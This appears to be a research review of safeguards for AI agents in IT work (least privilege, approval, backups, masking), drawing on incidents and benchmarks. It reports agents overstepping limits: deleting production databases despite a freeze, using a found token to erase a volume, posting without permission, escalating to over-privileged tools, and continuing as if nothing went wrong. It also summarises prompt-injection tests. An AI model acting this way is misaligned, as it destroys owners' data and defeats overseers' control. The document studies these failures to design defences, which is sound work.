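| Safeguard | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based access by job | Nothing | Nothing | Perhaps stopped it |
| Least privilege for the task | Stopped it | Probably stopped it | Stopped it |
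| Masking of customer data | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Human approval | Probably stopped it | Probably stopped it | Perhaps stopped it |
| Delayed deletion and separate backups | Limited the loss | Unclear | Limited the loss |

Restricting access by role alone would not reliably have prevented these incidents. A developer's role on Replit would have included permission to change the app's only database. AWS did use roles, but an error in one of them allowed the action. At PocketOS, the result would have depended on whether the role included permission to delete storage.

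Of the three safeguards, least privilege would have helped most in the recorded incidents. It would have kept the Replit agent away from live data and limited the PocketOS agent's token to changing domains. Whether it would have helped in the Kiro case is less certain. Replacing an environment is an ordinary way to repair a cloud system, so the engineers' request may have needed delete permissions.

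These verdicts benefit from hindsight. SaaStr did not know that it had only one database, Amazon did not expect the engineer's permissions to be so broad, and PocketOS did not know what its token could do. A least-privilege policy would not have corrected these misunderstandings. Someone would have had to test the credentials, for example by trying to delete a disposable volume with the domain token.

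Masking customer data would not have prevented any of the three incidents. However, the PocketOS agent used a token it found in a file, so a credential broker, which hides secrets from the agent, would have helped if PocketOS had moved the token into it and deleted the copy in the file.

How well human approval works depends on what the reviewer can see. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examines nine incidents, some of them against a rule that prohibits running a destructive tool without prior authorisation.

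The rule would have flagged the Replit deletion if Replit had declared the database tool destructive and logged its use. It works less well for shell commands, because a reviewer can't see everything a command will delete just by approving it. The PocketOS agent used such a command. A reviewer could have seen that it would delete a volume, but the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, with nothing to connect it to production. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the volume belonged to staging, and a hurried reviewer could have made the same guess.

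An approval rule that exists only in the conversation can also be lost. In one of the nine incidents, the AI assistant OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta. She believed that the agent had lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its conversation history to save space.

Reviewing the agent's plan before it was carried out might have prevented a similar loss that Nolan describes. Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation treated the live system as duplicates that were safe to remove and erased the site's network, services and database. AWS support helped restore the data. Grigorev blamed himself for letting the agent make and execute the changes, which removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

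Delayed deletion and separate backups do not prevent an agent's mistakes, but they also do not depend on anyone predicting them. However, agents do damage in ways other than deletion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 reported incidents and exploits involving files. Deletions make up 39% of the reports, and writes, such as replacing real content with generated data, make up 44%. A 48-hour delay on deletions does not bring back an overwritten file. Someone also has to notice the damage in time, and in 68% of the reports that record the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

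### The missing disclosure case

Testing masking fairly requires an incident in which an agent disclosed data, but no public case of that kind is documented in as much detail as these three. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of 199 incidents, mentions coding agents that pushed internal screenshots to public repositories under employees' accounts. Text masking would not have removed anything from those images. The study of file incidents mentions leaked API keys and login credentials, which a broker might have protected.

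In a better-known case at Meta in March 2026, an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum and a colleague used an agent to analyse it, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. The agent posted an answer without permission. An employee followed the advice and exposed sensitive data to unauthorised colleagues for more than two hours. Masking the agent's input would not have helped, because the data did not pass through the agent. Requiring approval before the agent posted might have helped, if the reviewer had spotted the error.

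Agents may disclose data more often than the few documented cases suggest. Customers notice a deleted database within hours, but a leaked record may leave no visible sign, and a company that discovers a leak has good reasons to keep quiet.

### What incident records cannot show

All of this evidence comes from runs that went wrong. Nobody publishes a count of the runs in which an agent with broad access worked without causing harm, or in which a narrow permission prevented a disaster. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that people seldom report cases where a control worked, so its counts cannot be used to estimate how often incidents happen or how effective any control is.

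A small calculation shows why the missing counts matter. Suppose that 90% of harmful incidents involve broad credentials. If B is that share and b is the share of all runs that use broad credentials, broad credentials multiply the risk of harm by

[B / (1 − B)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)].

Suppose 90% of recorded incidents involved broad credentials. If half of all runs use broad credentials, incidents are 9 times as frequent in those runs as in runs with narrow credentials, which would be a strong argument for narrowing them. If 90% of all runs use broad credentials, incidents are equally frequent in both groups and provide no evidence that narrow credentials are safer. The public records show at best the share of incidents that involved broad credentials, and never the share of all runs that used them.

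Even a company that knew both figures would have to be careful about crediting narrower access for the difference, because teams that narrow access may also test their backups and train their staff. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) includes a formula, R + √(R(R − 1)), for how strong a hidden factor must be to explain a risk ratio R entirely. For a ratio of 9, the hidden factor would have to be associated with both broad access and harm by a factor of about 17.5, which is unlikely. For a ratio of 1.5, a factor of about 2.4 would be enough.

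The incidents that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and then the report has to reach a database and be judged within its scope. If half of all incidents passed each filter, only one in 64 would appear in the database. Dramatic accidents with vocal, English-speaking victims have the best chance of appearing. Lemkin and Crane both told their stories on social media, and the Kiro case became public only because employees talked to a newspaper.

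The choice of which records to count can reverse a conclusion. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* catalogues 199 incidents, of which 72 caused harm in the wild. Of those 72, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injections, which suggests that companies should worry mostly about honest mistakes and overeager agents. In the full catalogue, however, the largest class is prompt injection against coding agents, with 27 incidents, because the catalogue also includes 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products. Part of this difference may come from reporting, since attackers have reasons to hide a successful injection and researchers have reasons to publish one.

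Individual records can also be wrong or incomplete. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry, lists "significant data loss" and does not mention that Railway recovered the data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives only an approximate date for the Kiro outage. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that public databases lack activity logs, system details and information about tools. An outsider would need this information to settle the argument over Kiro, starting with the commands it ran and whether anyone approved them.

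Aviation records near misses better than AI does, through a mature system of confidential reports. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends similar logging for AI and working directly with companies that hold audit data. A company that runs agents can start with its own records by counting the calls its policy checks block, the actions its reviewers reject, and the total number of runs.

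## How well access limits hold in tests, and what they cost in finished work

Incident records leave out runs in which a limit prevented harm or blocked something useful. Researchers can count both in controlled tests, because they decide beforehand which calls are legitimate. Some have tested whether an agent follows limits stated only in its instructions. Others have enforced limits and measured how much work the agent still finishes.

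### Limits that exist only in the instructions

In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) tested whether models would stay within a list of permitted tools. The 507 tools were modelled on real services, such as the payment company Stripe, and grouped into domains such as payments, analytics and identity. Each of the 200 tasks tempted an agent from one domain to use a tool from another. In one task, a user claiming to be the chief financial officer orders an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. The model had 71 to 182 tools to choose from, depending on the domains involved.

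Three models did all 200 tasks under three conditions. The table shows how often each chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No instruction | Told which tools are permitted | Behind a filtering proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The paper's results show that the rates of 48% to 68% come from the condition with no instruction, although its abstract presents them as violations by models that were told not to use the tools. The middle column is therefore the fair measure of how often models disobeyed. The instruction, which listed every permitted tool and forbade all others, reduced violations a great deal for Llama but very little for Qwen. Requests that implied the forbidden action without naming it still worked on Qwen in 58% of cases, and false claims of authority worked on Claude Haiku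 in 22%.

These rates probably overstate how often the models would break the rule in ordinary use, because Uppala forced them to call a tool in every task. A separate test let the models decline to call a tool and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the same kind of instruction, Claude Haiku made no call in 99 cases and Llama in only 13. Uppala also tried only one wording of the instruction, and another might work better. Even so, a 4% failure rate is too high for an agent whose forbidden tools include one that deletes a database. A company also could not have predicted from the models' general ability which ones would follow the instruction. The freeze that Replit's agent broke was an instruction of this kind.

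The zeros in the last column follow from the proxy's design. The proxy leaves forbidden tools out of the list it gives the model and checks each call again before passing it on, so a call to a hidden tool fails even if planted text supplies the tool's name. The result shows that the proxy works as intended but does not measure the models' behavior. Listing the tools through the proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds of processing, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to respond.

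The proxy identifies each agent by a signed token, so an attacker who steals the signing key can claim any role. It also depends on accurate descriptions in the tool registry, and it does not stop an agent from passing work to another agent with broader permissions. Because it filters by domain, a payments agent can still refund the wrong customer.

### Agents that use more privilege than they need

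An agent can stay within its permissions and still choose a needlessly powerful tool. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 simulated scenarios. Each offers three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, and any one of the six can complete the task. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this, because an agent that needs a higher-privilege tool does nothing wrong by using it.

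One of their case studies closely resembles the orders ticket. A user asks for a higher request limit on an inventory service in a staging environment. Three of the tools change only that environment, but the model Qwen3-4B instead started with an administrator's override that skips the normal checks.

The test also made the first call to any lower-privilege tool fail with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. A second call to the same tool would have succeeded. The agent had five turns. Yang and colleagues counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege tools.

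Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The infrastructure scenarios, which cover cloud services and the software that deploys to them, are the closest to IT operations. In those scenarios, rates ranged from 7.1% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 64.3% for Qwen3-8B, and nine of the 11 models did worse than on the benchmark as a whole.

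Errors caused much of the escalation. Of the 53 scenarios in which GPT-5.2 used a higher-privilege tool, it did so immediately in only five, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The measure is strict, since an engineer whose first two tools had both failed might also use a higher-privilege one. But companies often call in an IT agent because something is failing, so it will usually work in these conditions. The PocketOS agent also began searching for another token after an error.

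Yang and colleagues tried three remedies. They first added a security principle to the agent's instructions, telling it to prefer the least privileged tool and to retry at the same privilege level before escalating. The agent then chose over-privileged tools less often, but the instruction helped less once the lower-privilege tools started to fail.

General safety training was no more reliable. One existing method, which trains agents to refuse harmful requests, cut Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7% but raised its rate of over-privileged choices from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Learning to refuse harmful requests does not teach a model which privileges to use for a harmless one, such as updating a staging service.

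Training the models specifically to prefer lower-privilege tools worked better. They first learned from 1,994 worked examples, then practised on simulated tasks. They earned 1 point for completing a task with lower-privilege tools and 0.3 for escalating after trying all of them, and lost 1 point for escalating too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Qwen3-4B ended at 39.7%, and a version of it that reasons step by step ended at 18.9%. All three models kept at least 95% of their earlier scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool selection.

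The training used new scenarios but the same pattern of errors as the test, so the improvement may be smaller with real tools that fail in other ways. A rate of 19% or 27% is also far too high for training to replace an enforced limit. Training is still worthwhile alongside a limit, because an agent that tends to choose weaker tools will hit the limit less often and do less harm where the limit is too loose.

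### Attacks stopped and tasks finished

Surapani and colleagues want access limits judged by wrong refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they stop, because an enforced limit that stopped every task would also stop every attack. Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack. It plants instructions in the text the agent reads, and measures how often the agent follows them and how often it completes the user's task.

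Researchers have used AgentDojo to test Progent and SEAgent, the two systems that check calls against rules or block forbidden paths, as well as three others:

- AgenTRIM, which Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, describe, shows the agent only the tools it needs for its current step. A second model checks any call that would change something.
- PAuth, from Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, has each server work out from the user's request which calls to expect, including the amounts and recipients. If the user asks to pay a quarter of a $400 balance, the bank accepts a payment of $100 and refuses one of $101.
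- Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, runs every agent and tool in a separate compartment on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs of its security properties. An agent can call only the functions that the kernel has given it permission to call.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | Task success about the same |
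| SEAgent | 0%, down from 39.1% | Wrongly refused 0% to 5.1% of tasks on another benchmark |
| PAuth | 0 of 634 off-task calls | 71 of 100 tasks ran without asking the user |
| seL4 design | 7%, down from 48% | No significant loss of finished tasks |

Progent achieved its result in its weakest setting, which automatically accepts every policy expansion. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded did so because the attacker's tools had names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. IT systems have many such near-duplicates, like the orders agent's two restart commands.

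Accounts differ on how Progent affects ordinary work. Shi and colleagues report that task success stayed about the same with and without attacks. Betser and colleagues, who took their figures for Progent from its paper, describe a clear loss. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which presents a rival system, includes a rerun of Progent with hand-written policies. Under attack, the agent using Progent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks, and no attack succeeded. Completion rates with the rival system were similar, at 58.8% and 86.7%. These results suggest that an agent can still work under tight limits, at least when a person has written the policies for a known set of tasks.

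Ji and colleagues measured SEAgent's effect on ordinary work with API-Bank, a benchmark with 52 tools. SEAgent wrongly refused none of the tasks that needed one or two tools and 5.13% of those that needed three or more. That percentage implies two refusals in 39 tasks, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 17%. In both cases the agent had read Wikipedia, which was labelled as untrusted, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues say that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent such refusals. It would also remove the protection against planted text on a site that almost anyone can edit. The same trade-off applies to the orders agent's log.

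SEAgent's policy checks took less than a hundredth of a second. Tasks that needed one tool took an average of 9.0 seconds with SEAgent and 10.8 without it, while those that needed two took 11.2 with it and 10.4 without. Results were worse in a second version of the test, which kept the original multi-turn conversations. With SEAgent, average correctness fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, and from 74.4% to 50.0% in tasks with two tools, while the time per task rose from about 2 seconds to between 3 and 6. That version also used a component that selects which parts of the earlier conversation the agent sees, so the access rules may not have caused the losses.

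AgenTRIM had the lowest attack success rate among the defences that come with AgentDojo, and the agent completed more tasks with it than without any protection. Narrower access alone may not explain the improvement, because AgenTRIM also divides tasks into short steps and keeps a summary of progress. Its protection depends heavily on the second model. AgenTRIM reveals a high-risk tool when the agent requests it, so if planted text leads an agent to request a money transfer, the second model has to refuse. Unlike the fixed rules in Progent and SEAgent, that model can make mistakes, and it adds a model call before each risky action.

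PAuth had to prompt the user in 29 of the 100 tasks because the request left out something the servers needed, such as the new amount of a rent payment. After Sharma and colleagues added the missing details, all 100 ran without a question. Working out the expected calls cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task. Most repair tickets resemble the incomplete requests. The orders ticket, for example, describes a test copy that keeps failing, but nobody can name the setting to change until the agent has found the fault. PAuth would suit a ticket to restart a named service, or the repair step after a diagnosis, much better than the diagnosis.

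Alhindi found that the kernel blocked 73% of attacks even when the attacker controlled the agent's code, which no instruction or training could have achieved. The remaining attacks show the limits of controlling access by function. The kernel checks which function the agent calls, not whether the request is genuine, so in Alhindi's example an accounts agent with permission to approve payments can approve a false invoice. The permissions are also fixed before the system starts. This suits a team of agents with one stable job, but an agent investigating an outage would have to start with access to every tool it might need.

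### The same request under broad and narrow credentials

When researchers run an agent once with a limit and once without, the model may choose different actions in the two runs, so a difference in harm may partly reflect chance. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) avoided this by recording each request once and replaying it from the same system state under a broad credential and three kinds of task-scoped credential. The main test used five small models and covered 128 scenarios with files, calendars, mail and payments.

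After reading planted text, the models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. The broad credential let 1,649 of them run, and the rest failed for other reasons. The task-scoped credentials blocked them all. With the broad credential, between 8.9% and 37.8% of all decisions led to harm, depending on the model. The requests were identical under both kinds of credential, so the difference in harm came from the credentials and not from how often the planted text fooled the models. Two harmful actions ran in cases where the model had not read any planted text.

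The task-scoped credentials blocked none of the 2,463 permitted requests. As with the filtering proxy, the test design largely guarantees this result, because Hagverdiyev had written down the correct actions and resources for each task in advance. The test shows that the software enforces a correct policy without adding errors, but not how often a company would write a correct policy for a new ticket. Most requests took about 2 milliseconds, or 14 to 24 milliseconds when a separate program evaluated the policy.

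Hagverdiyev also gave each model one more step after a refusal. Depending on the model, 54% to 100% of these steps were safe, meaning the model made a permitted call or stopped calling tools. A safe step does not show that the model finished the task. A small trial on six AgentDojo tasks measured finished work. Without planted text, the agent completed 9 of 24 runs with broad credentials and 9 of 24 with narrow ones. With planted text, it completed 5 of 24 with broad credentials and 6 of 24 with narrow ones, while successful attacks fell from 11 to none. Narrow access did not reduce finished work in this trial, but the trial is too small to rule out a moderate loss.

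Uppala's results suggest that hiding forbidden tools can either raise or lower a model's success rate on legitimate requests. Across 140 such requests, it raised Llama's rate from 73.6% to 82.1% and lowered Qwen's from 59.3% to 48.6%, although the proxy never refused a permitted call. A shorter list of tools may make the right one easier to find, but some models evidently handle it worse.

### What a small rate of wrong refusals does

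Harmful calls are rare, so even a control that rarely makes mistakes can refuse many more harmless calls than harmful ones. If an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are harmful, a control that wrongly refuses 2% of the harmless calls will stop about 200 of them (0.02 × 9,990) and at most 10 harmful ones.

In general, let π be the share of calls that are harmful, t the share of those that the control stops, and f the share of harmless calls that it refuses. The share of refusals that are correct is

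πt / [πt + (1 − π)f].

In the example, even if a control refuses every harmful call (t = 1), fewer than one in 20 of its refusals are correct. For half of them to be correct, it would need to refuse only about 0.1% of harmless calls.

The chance of a wrong refusal also grows with the number of calls in a task. If a repair takes 20 harmless calls and the control refuses each with a probability of 2%, the chance of no refusals is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about one repair in three would hit at least one. This calculation assumes that refusals are independent, which is not true of fixed rules because they give the same call the same answer every time. Wrong refusals under fixed rules are therefore concentrated in a few kinds of task, and the policy's owner can find and correct the faulty rule.

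Not all published rates fit this calculation. SEAgent's 5.13% and PAuth's 29 questions are based on counts of tasks, whereas Hagverdiyev counted individual requests. A company should therefore measure its own rate per call and separately count the tasks that fail.

Whether 200 stopped calls are too many depends on what happens after each one. If the agent gets an error and succeeds with a narrower query a second later, 200 refusals are worth accepting to save one customer table. If each refusal wakes an engineer or delays a repair during an outage, the company will probably loosen the policy. A refusal may also push the agent towards a riskier route. Yang and colleagues tested temporary errors rather than refusals, but agents that escalate after a lost connection may well do the same after a denied request. Including a narrower call that would succeed in the error message should reduce both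 problems.

### Letting privilege expand during planning

A policy that expands when needed could avoid some wrong refusals without granting broad access from the start. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose giving an agent a small set of permanent permissions and letting it borrow others for a limited time. The owner sets the most the agent can ever borrow. Each borrowed permission uses part of a budget that refills gradually, and the agent sees how much each option would use before choosing. When the budget runs out, the system withdraws all borrowed permissions.

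The price per minute is

s × Σ hw.

Here w is the power of each borrowed permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The factor s rises as the session approaches a combination that the organisation forbids, which in the main example is untrusted text, sensitive data, and the ability to change something or send data out. If φ is the share of the forbidden combination already present, s = 1 / (1 − φ).

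Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to fix public software after reading untrusted public comments. One of the three elements is present, so s is 1.5 and reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. With write access as well, two elements are present, so s rises to 3 and the rate becomes 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. Over 20 minutes, an agent that starts with read access and adds write access for only six minutes, once it has found the fault, uses 93 units. An agent that holds both permissions for the full 20 minutes uses 240.

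The prices are meant to change the agent's choices, but the budget and the forbidden combination still apply if the agent ignores the prices. In a second example, planted text leads the agent to collect private code. It obtains access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out, but it cannot publish what it has read, because doing so would complete the forbidden combination. The budget limits how long an agent holds access, but Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a disclosure takes only seconds.

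The same rule would block the orders agent's restart, because the agent's log contains customers' text, the database holds sensitive records, and a restart changes the system. The retailer could avoid this by labelling the query for address formats as non-sensitive, since it returns no personal details. It could also have one agent diagnose the fault and pass a checked summary to another that makes the repair. Both options require people to do careful work that a flexible policy was supposed to reduce.

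These examples are simulations with chosen numbers, and nobody has yet shown that agents respond to such prices. Parkinson and colleagues propose a test with four groups of agents. One group would get no information about privilege, one an instruction to prefer less of it, one visible prices without enforcement, and one visible prices with an enforced budget. They think the idea could fail if agents ignore the prices or save so much budget that they leave tasks unfinished. Yang and colleagues' results with instructions give some reason to expect that agents will ignore the prices, although a price on each tool is more specific than a general principle.

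### How far the benchmarks resemble IT operations

AgentDojo tests personal assistant tasks, such as paying a bill, booking a hotel or answering an email. Each tool does one clear thing, and a short request usually determines which calls are necessary. The orders agent, however, has to find out what is wrong before anyone can say which calls it needs. Agents in IT operations also use command lines, where one tool can do almost anything, so results from tests with separate tools probably overstate how well the same limits would work in IT operations.

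The attacks in AgentDojo also differ from the main risks. AgentDojo tests whether an agent follows planted instructions, but no attacker took part in the accidents at Replit, AWS and PocketOS. An attack success rate of 0% therefore does not mean an agent will never delete the wrong volume by mistake. Nor can AgentDojo show that Progent, which refuses by default, guards against such mistakes better than SEAgent, since both have attack success rates close to zero.

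AgentDojo's scoring can also miss harmful behaviour. *Bounded Agents* points out that the benchmark sometimes doesn't count an attack as successful even though the agent made the call the attacker wanted, for example because the agent had not yet read the data the attacker was after. In a live system, that call might still have done damage.

Many of the tests used old or small models, which inflates the benefit of access limits. In Progent's main test, which used GPT-4o, about 40% of attacks succeeded without a defense. With Claude Sonnet 4, Shi and colleagues measured 6.8% without Progent and 0.5% with it. A newer model may obey planted text even less often, so a limit would prevent fewer attacks, though each could do just as much harm. A fixed rule blocks the same actions whichever model is used, and this is the most transferable result in these studies.

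Ji and colleagues also ran SEAgent on what they call the AWS benchmark, but despite its name, the tasks they used concern travel and mortgages. The tools were simulated, and the researchers switched off policy enforcement for that test. Yang and colleagues' infrastructure and database scenarios are much closer to IT work. In one, an agent must return a production service from version 2.4.1 to 2.4.0, either through the normal deployment system or with a command that bypasses it. But these tools are also simulated, and the scenarios measure which tool an agent prefers, not whether it can repair a real fault under tight permissions.

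A company can get more relevant evidence by adapting Hagverdiyev's method to its own tickets. It would collect the calls its agents made during past repairs, check them against a proposed policy without running them, and have an engineer judge each refusal. This would show which repairs the policy would have interrupted and which harmful calls it would have stopped. It would not show what an agent does after a refusal, so the company would also need to rerun some of the repairs in a test environment with the policy switched on.

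## Whether masking protects the data and leaves the agent able to work

Access limits don't alter permitted calls, but masking changes the text the agent reads, so it can spoil a repair that the access policy allows. Salesforce switched masking off for its agents because it found that masking interfered too much with their work. Other vendors still offer it.

### Why the vendors disagree

Salesforce objects that masking adds delay and makes it harder for an agent to plan and carry out its work. Many of its customers reported less accurate answers with masking on. In its example, a user asks an agent to look up one customer account and list similar ones. The agent needs the first account's details to judge which others are similar, but masking may hide those details. The company gives no measurements of the delay or the lost accuracy.

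Salesforce's training page *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking* describes two cases in which masking software hides too much. In the first, a user asks for help downloading an Amazon app, but the software masks "Amazon" as a company name, so the model cannot tell which app the user means. In the second, the software mistakes a ten-digit sales order number for a US phone number. IT tickets often contain product names and long numbers, so both errors are likely there too.

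Instead of masking data, Salesforce relies on access controls, guardrails that customers define, and agreements that stop model providers from keeping customer data. It also announced plans to host Anthropic's Claude models inside its own network boundary. The agreements and hosting deal with the concern that a provider might store customer data. They do not stop an agent that has read a real address from sending it to the wrong person, so the access controls and guardrails have to prevent that.

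ServiceNow's *User data usage policy for Now Assist* (2024) warns that masking could make results less accurate because the prompt lacks specific data, and lets customers decide whether to use it. The policy covers ServiceNow's AI features generally, not agents specifically. UiPath says its masking works "without interrupting automation flows or degrading LLM performance", but cites no test. If a customer turns masking on without a licence that includes it, UiPath's agents fail, so that nobody wrongly assumes the data is protected.

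### How much sensitive data detectors find

Two measures describe a detector's accuracy. Recall is the share of sensitive items that it finds, and precision is the share of the items it flags that really are sensitive:

recall = found / (found + missed)

precision = found / (found + false alarms)

Low recall exposes data, and low precision hides text that the agent may need.

*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma et al., 2026) compared four redaction designs on 100 synthetic resumes, which contained 900 personal values to remove and 600 business terms, such as skills and employers, to keep. All four designs searched for the resume owner's name, which the system already knew. Beyond that, one used only pattern matching, and another used Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector, which adds a name-recognition model. The other two were hybrids that used name recognition for people and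 pattern matching for everything else.

| Design | Recall | Median time per resume |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 88.9% | 0.20 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 37.59 ms |
| Hybrid with Presidio | 100% | 30.23 ms |
| Hybrid without Presidio | 100% | 13.48 ms |

No design masked a business term. The patterns missed only the names of the applicants' references, but they missed one in every resume.

These times weaken Salesforce's complaint about delay. A typical model call took 9,120 milliseconds, so even Presidio would add only 0.41%. But the resumes averaged just 523 characters. If the time grows in proportion to length, Presidio would need about 3.6 seconds for a log of 50,000 characters.

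The perfect recall is less impressive because all the resumes followed one template and drew on ten first names, ten surnames and five reference names. Yashwant and colleagues also wrote a list of exceptions by hand. Without it, the name-recognition designs would have masked the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person's name.

Presidio did far worse on more varied text. In *BodhiPromptShield*, Ma, Wu and Yan (2026) ran it on 300 documents from a public collection, and it left 52.2% of identifiers readable. It left 8.9% readable in records of 493 agent tasks, where most identifiers were ordinary names and email addresses. A detector they trained left 7.4% readable in the documents and 1.8% in the task records, but it also removed 20% and 25% of the harmless text, compared with 3% and 7% for Presidio. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of anonymisation tools, reports that the risk that someone can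 still be identified from text processed by Presidio almost doubles when the text is not in English.

Detectors work much better when they are trained on the kind of text they will handle. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained detectors on German emails and reached 92% to 94% recall, with similar precision. Recall on legal documents was 94% to 96%. Results were worse on a small collection of clinical texts with few labelled examples. Most companies have no labelled logs of their own to train on.

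*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), the hardest recent test, evaluated 35 models on 200 hand-labelled documents from 11 domains, about half of them based on real documents. It separates items that must always be redacted, such as API keys, from items whose sensitivity depends on the context. Its R-Score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises false alarms and imprecise boundaries as well as misses, so it is not the same as recall. Large general-purpose models averaged 0.71, while the best small detectors, including OpenAI's Privacy Filter, reached 0.58.

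Brynjólfsson and colleagues also asked 85 people to redact some of the documents. The participants removed 89.4% of the items that must always be redacted but only 47.7% of the context-dependent ones. Some removed nearly all of the context-dependent items and others almost none. A detector's recall on these items depends on whose judgement counts as correct, so each company has to decide whether, for example, an employee's job title should reach the model.

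Large models redact better, but using one hosted outside the company would mean sending it the original log. A company with enough computing power could run an open-weight model itself. One such model, Qwen3.5, scored 0.80 on the 48 documents that Brynjólfsson and colleagues used to compare models with people. The people's majority decisions scored 0.77.

IT logs contain passwords and keys as well as personal data. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for agents' runs and reports that its pattern-based secret scanner misses passwords, among other secrets, including database connection strings, several cloud providers' key formats and bearer tokens (which work for anyone who holds them). A credential broker does not depend on such a scanner.

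### What 95% recall leaves in a log

Suppose a log contains 50 sensitive items and a detector finds 95% of them. On average it misses 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 items. If the misses are independent, the chance that it masks all 50 is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077,

or about 8%. About twelve logs in thirteen would therefore expose at least one item. For an even chance of a clean log, recall would have to be 98.6%, and for a 95% chance it would have to be about 99.9%.

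Misses are rarely independent, because a detector tends to fail on the same kind of item each time. In the resume test, the patterns found eight of the nine personal values in each resume. If misses were independent, about 35% of the resumes would have been fully masked, since (8/9)⁹ ≈ 0.35. None were, because every resume named a reference and the patterns missed that name each time. Clustering can also help a company. If a detector fails only on one rare format, most logs will be clean and a few will expose many items. The average of 2.5 exposed items is the same whether or not the misses cluster.

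Language models that rewrite text to remove private details also do better on individual details than on whole records. In *Privasis* (2026), most models removed more than 90% of the private details in a record, but leading models fully cleaned only 64% to 70% of the records in the standard test and 10% to 13% in a harder one.

Masking can therefore greatly reduce the personal data an agent sees, but a company should still treat a masked log as personal data. Masking the log does not by itself make a task one of the "non-sensitive" tasks that ASD's ACSC and its partners would allow agents to handle.

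### Identifying people from the text that remains

Even when masking has perfect recall, the remaining details can identify someone, like the remote worker on parental leave in Snyder's example. *SurrogateShield* (2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that a ZIP code, a date of birth and a gender together single out 87% of Americans. *AgentDoxx* (2026), a study of agents that identify people using web search, describes how researchers matched anonymous Netflix ratings with public film reviews. An agent with access to the staff directory could look for Snyder's remote worker in the same way.

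How often a language model can recover masked values depends on the task. *SurrogateShield* reports that, in a trial with 100 queries, a model recovered 1.53% of the values behind placeholders and none of those behind realistic substitutes. Ma and colleagues set an easier task, in which the model had to choose the missing value from four candidates. It chose correctly 64.0% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Larger models did hardly better than small ones, which suggests that the clues in the surrounding text were obvious. The easier task is closer to the situation of an insider who already has a shortlist, such as the members of one department.

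Ma and colleagues also asked a person to judge whether each of 102 samples still revealed a particular private fact. All the unmasked samples did, compared with 24% to 53% of the masked ones, depending on the method. These rates are rough because each method had only 17 samples. A language model's answers to the same questions matched the person's hardly more often than chance would predict, so privacy scores that come only from an automated judge may be unreliable.

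According to *RAT-Bench*, most identifications in its harder texts after processing by name-recognition tools such as Presidio came from names and other direct identifiers that the tools had missed. This suggests that catching more of these identifiers would improve such tools more than hiding further context. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) describes a study that found a low risk of language models identifying people in well-anonymised Swiss court rulings, though the study warned that the risk might grow.

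An agent can also disclose a secret without naming anyone. Ma and colleagues gave an agent 200 tasks that involved private information, such as writing a message based on earlier notes. Masking with typed placeholders or dummy values cut the share of exact identifiers in the agent's final action from 13.7% to between 2.1% and 3.1%. The share of tasks in which the agent revealed a secret fell much less, from 38.0% to between 28.5% and 37.5%, because readers of a message about PERSON_1 can still learn what that person did.

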